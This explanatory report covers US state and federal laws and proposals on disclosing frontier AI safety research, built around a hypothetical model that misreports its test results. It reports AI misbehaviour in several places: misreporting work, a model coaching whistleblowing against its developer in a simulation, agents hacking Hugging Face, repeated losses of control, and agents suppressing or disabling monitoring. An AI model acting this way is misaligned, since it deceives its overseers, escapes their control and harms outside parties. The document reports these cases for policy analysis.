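# Proposals to Require or Reward the Publication of Frontier AI Safety Research

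## Safety research inside AI companies and why some of it stays unpublished

AI safety research is the study of whether an AI system behaves as intended, what harm it could do and how to prevent that harm. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies have the models, the computing power and the records of how people use their products. For the most part, they also decide which results to publish. Legislators and researchers have proposed many ways to change that, from laws that require disclosure to grants and legal protections that reward it.

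Developers already publish a good deal. Besides research papers, they issue system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which set out how a company identifies and limits severe risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and add that most risk management remains voluntary. Developers' research papers are also influential. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six leading US universities in the sample.

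How much safety research exists depends on how it is defined. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted only technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues included work on products already in use, added Meta and Microsoft, and covered January 2020 to March 2025. They found 383 company papers and 795 university papers. Safety research also overlaps with capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Anyone drafting a requirement to publish "safety research" has to specify whether it covers such work.

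### Findings, methods and artefacts

A safety project can produce findings, methods and artefacts, and a company can release or withhold each separately. A finding is a result about how a model behaves, such as a measured rate of deception. A method is a technique for making models safer or testing them, described well enough for others to use. Artefacts are the code, data, logs and sometimes model weights that others need to check or repeat the work. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves.

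In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer gives its new model 1,000 coding tasks and finds that it misreports test results in 120 of them (12%), for instance by saying that the software passed tests the model never ran. The company's researchers then change the training, and the rate falls to 3%. One can compare laws and proposals by asking whether each would make public the 12% figure, the change in training, both or neither.

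The 12% and the 3% are findings, and the change in training is a method. The artefacts are the 1,000 tasks, the code that scored them, the transcripts and the two versions of the model. Customers who read the 12% figure in a system card know to check the model's work, but the figure does not help a rival whose model has the same fault. A description of the training change does help the rival, even if the company never publishes the 12% figure. Without the tasks and transcripts, outsiders can't verify the figure or the effect of the training change. This problem is common in AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) classifies 94% of the papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 as empirical. To check an experiment, readers need the code, the data and an explicit account of what the researchers did, whereas they can check a mathematical proof on the page.

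### Who could receive it

Ordinary publication reaches everyone at once, including customers, academics, journalists, plaintiffs' lawyers, competitors, and people who want to misuse the model. A company can also disclose research to a narrower audience, and most disputes over disclosure are about who should receive it.

Government is one such audience. A regulator that learned of the 12% could ask why the model went on sale, and a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute) could try the same tasks on other companies' models. Independent evaluators, outside organisations such as the nonprofit METR that examine developers' models or practices, would mainly want the artefacts, to check whether the 3% holds up on tasks the company did not pick. Rival developers have the most direct use for the method, but they are also the audience a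 company least wants to help.

The same material can be shared with different audiences in different levels of detail. For records of how deployed systems behave, Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics capped samples and accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, while regulators keep subpoena-like powers. However, sharing a training change with a regulator in confidence does not make other companies' models safer.

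### Why a company may hold work back

Most unpublished safety research probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next model, and a series of small engineering fixes may never seem like material for a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, is mostly about worse motives, but it says these two reasons likely explain most of the unpublished work.

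"Safety hoarding" is the essay's term for withholding safety research for commercial advantage. In the invented case, paying customers want a coding assistant that tells the truth about its tests, so the company that has the training change has a better product. A developer might also withhold a technique in the hope that stricter rules will catch its competitors unprepared. Or it might find a safeguard too expensive to run and want to avoid questions about why it isn't using it. The essay cites the self-driving car industry as a precedent. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry in 2025 about why companies rarely share crash data, and the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their employers an edge.

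Embarrassment is another reason some safety research stays unpublished. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an experiment that Anthropic had published about its own model, Claude. In the simulated scenario, a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test, a simulated version of the chief executive dismissed the concern, and Claude went on to coach an employee in whistleblowing. Anthropic had described the behaviour as misaligned and in need of study, and the Bureau presented the results as raising questions about whether people can control AI. Even when such coverage is fair, it discourages companies from measuring and disclosing faults, because a company that reports a 12% fault looks worse, for a while, than a competitor that never measured.

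Legal exposure also discourages publication, since plaintiffs can cite a published fault in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues, writing about usage logs, call the companies' opacity "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

Some safety research is hazardous to publish, and keeping it secret may be right. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards helps attackers for as long as that model is in use, and some safety techniques would also make rivals' models more powerful. Delaney and colleagues think research on how to read a model's internal workings is relatively harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is not. The essay adds two less obvious risks. Preliminary results may set off a false alarm, and a paper that describes AI systems misbehaving could, in principle, teach later models trained on internet text to expect that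 of themselves. Alex Turner, the researcher who raised the worry about training, does not think people should stop writing about the subject.

A company might withhold the 12% because it fears headlines and lawsuits, and the training change because of rivalry with other companies. A rule that overcomes one of these motives may not affect the other.

### How good the evidence is

Most of what outsiders know about withheld research comes from people who have worked at the companies. In the best-known account, published by the Financial Times in April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists said the company had made its vetting of papers stricter to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals,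 as Investing.com relayed in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former researchers also said the company had held back work in which Google's own models did worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A wish to guard technical secrets does not explain why a company would withhold work on a rival's weaknesses, though caution about publicity might.

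That account is about AI research in general, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The same is true of the closest thing to a measurement, Strauss and colleagues' count of generative AI papers. They see "some evidence" that the number published fell between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they tracked, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest competition as one cause and DeepMind's shift from pure research to building the Gemini models as another. But they cite the same Financial Times article for the competitive explanation, so their count is not independent evidence of motive.

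The LessWrong essay deals specifically with safety research and relies on anecdotal evidence from four unnamed people, two former OpenAI employees and two Anthropic researchers. One of the former OpenAI employees, a policy researcher, said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. The other said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. One Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that not everything comes out. The other, asked more recently, said that researchers are generally very free to publish, though teams often weigh the usefulness of the research against the effort of publishing it.

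The essay also collects conflicting public remarks. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the safety work there goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, replied that most of its work on existential risk is published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. The essay is confident only that some safety research stays internal and is much more tentative about why, since its evidence of four conversations and a comment thread doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

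Newer evidence, from October 2026, is firmer because the companies themselves acknowledge having a say in what is published, but it concerns outside evaluators more than in-house papers. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic's own agreement with METR gives the evaluator's staff access much like an employee's, but not to model architectures, the models' internal designs. Reuters reported that both companies had sought control over what evaluators publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). A fuller summary, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control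 instead of safety"), reports that Anthropic said it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, who still choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential information. When researchers reported on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers maintained that the main conclusions remained.

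The same Wall Street Journal story is mainly about three safety researchers OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of model architectures to an outside safety researcher. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Since neither side has made the underlying facts public, the case is poor evidence of suppression. It does show a practical difficulty, because safety researchers may need to discuss a model's design, which can also be its developer's most valuable secret.

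Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had grown guarded about negative findings and that at least two employees left over it. The research was economic, on subjects such as job losses, so the article should not carry much weight in this argument, though it is sometimes brought into it.

However, companies do publish some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's whistleblowing experiment. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI points to its papers on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, which this report classes as findings, and to the tests it released for others to run, which are artefacts. Nobody outside the companies can tell what proportion of their safety research is published. Delaney and colleagues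 say that their method misses unpublished work. They found no papers on limiting the damage from a model that its own developer does not trust, but a count of publications cannot show whether the three companies were neglecting that subject or working on it in private.

### The economic case for stepping in

The argument for intervention holds even if developers are not conspiring and have no bad motives. Suppose that publishing a safety result would cost the developer that found it 10, counting staff time and lost advantage, and would be worth 3 to each of five other developers, perhaps because they would not need to repeat the work. The other developers would gain 15 in total, so the six companies together would be better off by 5. But the developer that found the result would bear the whole cost and receive none of the benefit, so it would keep the result to itself.

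Economists call knowledge of this kind a public good because one developer's use leaves no less for the others, and the finder cannot easily charge for the result once it is out. In theory the five could each pay the finder 2, which would cover its cost and leave each of them 1 better off, but each would rather let the other four pay. They also cannot tell what the result is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

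Suppose publishing a safety finding would leave the company that made it 10 worse off and others 15 better off. A government could order the company to publish and bear that loss, or pay it slightly more than 10 to publish. The payment can be smaller if publishing also brings the company benefits, such as recruits and customers. If those benefits are worth 7, any payment over 3 is enough. If they are worth more than 10, the company will publish without an order or payment, which is presumably why so much safety research is already published.

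The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. With only three other developers, the benefit falls to 9, and requiring publication produces a net loss of 1. With five developers and an expected 6 of harm from misuse, the total is 15 − 10 − 6 = −1, so secrecy is again the better policy. The example also leaves out any benefit to people who are not developers, including outside researchers, users, and people who would suffer from an accident. A reader who replied to the LessWrong essay argued that a business choosing an AI supplier bears only a very small share of catastrophic risk, so it will pay little to reduce that risk and has no obvious reason to reward a supplier for sharing safety research with competitors. If that is right, the true benefit could be far above 15. These figures are illustrative, and none of the studies above provides real ones.

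The example also assumes that the safety result already exists. A developer that expects to have to publish every safety technique has less reason to look for new ones, and *On closed-door AI safety research* raises the possibility that companies would respond to a publication mandate by investing less in safety or relabelling the work as capabilities research. Paying companies to publish avoids that problem, though some of the money would go to papers they would have published anyway.

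## State transparency laws: California, New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to require frontier developers to publish safety information. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York require companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and to summarise the results of their risk assessments. None of the three laws requires companies to publish safety research as such, or pays them to publish.

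### The argument from tobacco and oil

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish what they know about their models and outsiders check it. It took no position on any particular bill.

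Much of the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues cite is historical and concerns companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies, but they conclude that policy should promote transparency about companies' "internal risk assessments and research findings".

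That history supports publishing findings much more than it supports publishing methods. Smokers needed to know that cigarettes caused cancer, but they had no use for instructions for making a safer one. In the invented coding case, the finding is the 12% rate of misreported test results, and the method is the change in training that cut it to 3%. The tobacco example also gives only limited support for disclosure, because independent researchers had published strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1950s and the companies still managed to confuse the public. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, which is why they want independent verification as well as disclosure.

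They answer the objections about trade secrets, security and cost by arguing that AI companies disclose so little that they could disclose more without giving up anything else of value. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about mitigations. They argue that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, that companies already produce much of the other information for their own use, and that governments could receive the sensitive parts in private. This argument is persuasive for a figure like the 12%, but much less so for the training change, which competitors don't know about and would like to learn.

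The legislature used some of this reasoning in the preamble to SB 53, where it noted that companies study the effects of their own technology and that access to information would benefit public trust. It also adopted the report's ideas of whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it did not adopt mandatory outside checks or the safe harbor that Bommasani and colleagues discuss for independent researchers who test models.

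### What companies must publish in California

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk from the largest models, apart from a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Suppose the company in the coding case is a large developer.

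It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations it then applies;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
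- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The definition of catastrophic risk determines how much of this applies to the 12%. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

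A coding assistant that misreports its tests might be on the way to evading control, or it might just be a faulty product. If the company treats the 12% as an ordinary product fault, its framework need not mention the subject. If it treats deception as a warning sign of losing control, it must describe how it tests for deception and what it does about it. It could probably meet that requirement with one sentence saying that it measures misreporting and retrains its models where necessary. Readers would learn that the company does this, but not how it measures misreporting or what it found.

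The transparency report comes closer to disclosing the results of safety work. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The developer can include all this in a system card.

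If the 1,000 coding tasks formed part of a catastrophic-risk assessment, SB 53 requires the company to summarise what it found, but not to give a rate, a sample size or an account of how it chose the tasks. A statement that the model occasionally misreported test results might be enough. If the company retrained the model before release and cut misreporting from 12% of tasks to 3%, it is unclear whether the summary would have to include the earlier figure. If the company never makes the model available to outsiders, it does not have to publish a transparency report.

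The company might mention the training change among the "other steps", perhaps by saying that it adjusted its training to reduce misreporting. No rival could reproduce the technique from that. Outsiders also could not check the 3%, because no clause requires the company to release the tasks, the scoring code, the transcripts or the two versions of the model. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but does not require it.

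### What only the state sees

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This requirement partly fills the gap for unreleased models. In the coding case, the company's own engineers might rely on the model to test security software, where a false pass could do more damage than in a customer's project. If the company assessed that danger as a catastrophic risk, the office would receive a summary, but the public could not obtain it because SB 53 exempts these documents from California's public records law.

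Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

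Even that category would probably exclude the 12%. It does not apply to behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and a model that lies to a user about software tests isn't necessarily subverting anyone's monitoring. The exclusion is sensible because, without it, a successful test for deception could trigger an incident report, which would give companies a reason to run fewer tests. But researchers usually discover deception through deliberate testing, so the exclusion keeps much of the relevant research out of incident reports.

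An incident report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information. Legislators may learn that a developer reported a deceptive model, but not which developer or how it fixed the problem.

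### Redaction, whistleblowers and penalties

A company may, without prior approval, redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Companies may not redact information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. A company that had included the 12% rate in its transparency report would struggle to justify removing it, though it could easily call a detailed training recipe a trade secret. However, a company has to justify only what it redacts, so it could leave the rate out of its summary without explanation. In practice, the freedom to summarise probably keeps more information from the public than the right to redact.

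SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. If a company considered misreporting by its model a sign of catastrophic risk, falsely announcing that its tests had found no deception would be legally risky, and saying nothing about deception would usually be safer.

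Employees could reveal what the company leaves out, but the new whistleblower protection covers only reports to certain people. It applies to staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection does not cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators, so a researcher who posted the 12% online or sent it to METR could not rely on it, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. If a protected employee sues and shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company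 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A company whose framework promised to publish every deception result could be liable for withholding the 12%, while one that had made no such promise could legally withhold it in most of the situations above.

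SB 53 therefore requires companies to publish their risk practices and summaries of some results, but not research that another scientist could use or check.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature first passed a bill rather different from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, and the two states share a definition of catastrophic risk. The outcome for the 12% and the training change would be no better in New York than in California.

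The laws differ most clearly in how quickly developers must report a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. But New York's 72 hours start only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's memo on the agreed amendments, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. A company that takes two weeks to make that determination could meet New York's deadline and still report no sooner than it would in California.

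*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to regulate developers, with the power to make rules. This could matter more than the deadline, because if that power extends to the contents of transparency reports, the office could require companies to give rates and sample sizes, which would make it much harder to report the 12% vaguely. SB 53 gives California's agencies no general rulemaking power. Large developers in New York will also have to pay a share of the department's costs and file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately or closely held, their owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. However, the final act includes no whistleblower protection or third-party audits, and MultiState reports that its fines are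 lower than those first proposed.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 1047 had included audits, but its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left them out of SB 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

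An auditor could be the first outsider to see the 12% rate. An auditor with access to the tasks and transcripts could check whether the rate fell to 3% and whether the company followed its framework after finding the fault. One with a narrower brief might confirm only that the company had followed a framework that never mentions deception. Even a thorough audit would make the finding public only if the auditor's published conclusions included it, and a certificate of compliance would not include it.

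In September 2026 California passed two laws on auditors and independent verification organisations. AB 1405 will require auditors to register with the state, meet independence and transparency requirements from 2029 and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. As Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to publish research.

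### What has happened under SB 53

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It concluded that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 fits the second group, since a dozen companies had already published safety frameworks when it took effect. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 companies that had voluntarily committed to publishing one, so a legal requirement could still increase the number of frameworks published, apart from any effect on their quality.

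On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The plan describes how the company evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. TensorFeed, a little-known AI news site whose account deserves some caution, reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and that both companies keep a separate voluntary policy that they can revise when they like. If so, separating binding commitments from more flexible ones is a predictable response to a law that penalises broken promises. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policies, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them.

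Outsiders know much less about the confidential filings. In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had given companies contact details for submitting reports but had not released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

The published frameworks do seem to have become fuller. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded developers' safety frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and Meta and xAI a D+. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. The institute still complained of "weak teeth", because some frameworks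 lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The timing suggests that legal deadlines helped, but it doesn't show how much was due to California rather than Europe. The institute also grades companies against its own view of good practice, not on whether a reader could learn something like the 12% from a transparency report.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical of the law itself. It scores SB 53 against ten principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and concludes that the act yields "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. This is fair to the frameworks but a little harsh on the transparency reports, which must summarise results. Because the analysis assesses the statute and dates from January 2026, it does not show what companies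 went on to publish.

The closest thing to enforcement is California's case against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair competition law prohibits illegal business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking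 incident* (2026). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, 400 times as much.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if the figure of 80 is right, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those episodes, because losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured or the episode meets the law's test for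 deception.

The Associated Press describes a discovery that comes closer to that test. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI also had to tell the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI would be the first to judge that, and any filing would be confidential. A month later the company published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers for other developers will probably notice that Bonta cites both disclosures in his lawsuit.

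## Federal bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, although its members and several AI companies put forward proposals in 2026. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It takes most of its disclosure rules from California's SB 53 and adds a federal regulator, mandatory audits and a clause that overrides the state laws.

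In the hypothetical coding case, auditors and officials would be much more likely to see the 12% rate of misreported tests under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53, and the public would be slightly more likely to see it. The company could still keep the training change secret.

### What the FRONTIER Act would make public

The bill sorts companies into three tiers. The lowest tier covers frontier developers in general, defined by SB 53's computing threshold. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

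Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. But the FRONTIER Act would require information on "each assessment" and its results, while SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments. A company that tested its model, retrained it and tested it again has arguably made two assessments, so it would have to report both the 12% and the 3%.

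That reading has limits, because a few lines later the bill calls these disclosures "summaries", and it never mentions rates, sample sizes or the tasks themselves. The company's lawyers could argue that a sentence about occasional misreporting is enough. The duty also applies only if the tests were part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines almost as California does.

Two other clauses would make vague reporting harder. A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" in its transparency report, and a report that gave the 3% without mentioning the retraining might do that. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for published reports. An ambitious Under Secretary might use that power to require rates and sample sizes,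 though a company could argue in court that the power to prescribe a format does not include the power to require specific content.

The redaction clause favours the company. It lets a developer remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". On any ordinary reading, the last category includes a training change that makes a model more honest, so the company could redact the change without arguing that it was a trade secret. The company would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but it could also describe the change so briefly that there was nothing to redact.

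### What auditors and officials would see

Every year, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company and a fee that did not depend on the result. The company would have to give the auditor access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the job, although it could forbid copying and require the work to be done on its premises. Within 30 days, the company would publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor would check only whether the company followed its own framework, so if the framework did not mention deception, the auditor would have little reason to read the coding transcripts.

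Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any material weakness. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that officials considered too broad.

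The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". In the coding case, a verifier could rerun the 1,000 tasks on both versions of the model and report whether the rate fell from 12% to 3%. Of all the bill's clauses, this one is closest to the way scientists check each other's work. Other researchers still could not repeat the test, because the company and the verifier would keep the tasks and transcripts, and the bill exempts information the Under Secretary receives this way from federal freedom of information law.

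The bill's incident rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody were hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but it would probably have required OpenAI to report most of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges. Its deception category matches California's, so the 12% would probably not count as an incident under the bill either.

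Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary regular summaries of internal-use risks, like those SB 53 requires. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these summaries and the incident reports. The public would get anonymised, aggregated information on incidents in an annual report to Congress, starting by January 2028.

The maximum penalty for breaking the disclosure rules is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation. A company that withheld a required report for 30 days could owe $30 million. The federal attorney general and the states that opt in could sue. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, though DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the preceding draft did.

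### How far Congress should override the states

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more argument than any of the disclosure duties. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

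The clause is broader than the duties that would replace those laws. It covers the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of catastrophic-risk testing. A state could not make a company publish how it measured the 12%, for example, and the federal bill would not clearly require it either. States could still protect children, set terms for the AI systems they buy, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

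Timing is also a problem, because frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until at least a year after enactment, while the preemption clause has no delay. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date and asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. That request seems modest, because California could otherwise lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules months before any federal framework existed.

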